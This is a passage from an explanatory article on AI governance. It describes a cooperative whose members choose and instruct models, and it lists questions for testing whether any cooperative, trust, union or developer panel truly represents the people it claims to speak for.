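Members also have limited control over the models. They choose among models that others have trained, including several Chinese models with published parameters. Schneider admits that these models still rely on stolen data and dirty energy. Members can vote to replace a model or add instructions to it, but they cannot change how ChatGPT answers its hundreds of millions of users. If many similar cooperatives grew, developers might compete for their business, and members would then influence models as customers do.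 The Inference Cooperative has only just recruited its first members and is a long way from having that influence.

### Questions for any body that claims to speak for people

Saward recommends asking of any such claim what the people it concerns make of it, and whether they have a chance to answer back. An observer could put these questions to a cooperative, a trust, a union or a developer's own panel:

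1. Whom exactly does it claim to speak for: its members, a profession, or everyone who uses the model?
2. Did those people authorise it to speak about model behaviour, or only to sell their data?
3. How many of them voted on this position, and how many disagreed?
4. Whom would the proposal affect who had no say in it, and did anyone ask them?
5. Who can remove the people in charge, and has anyone ever done so?
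6. What share of its income comes from the developer it is advising, and would it lose that income if it criticised the developer publicly?
7. Would the proposal bring its own members money or work?
8. Who chose the questions, and could participants add their own?
9. Did it publish the reasons for its position and the arguments against it?
10. Can the developer ignore the result, and if so, does it have to explain why?
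11. Who will check next year whether the model does what the developer agreed to?
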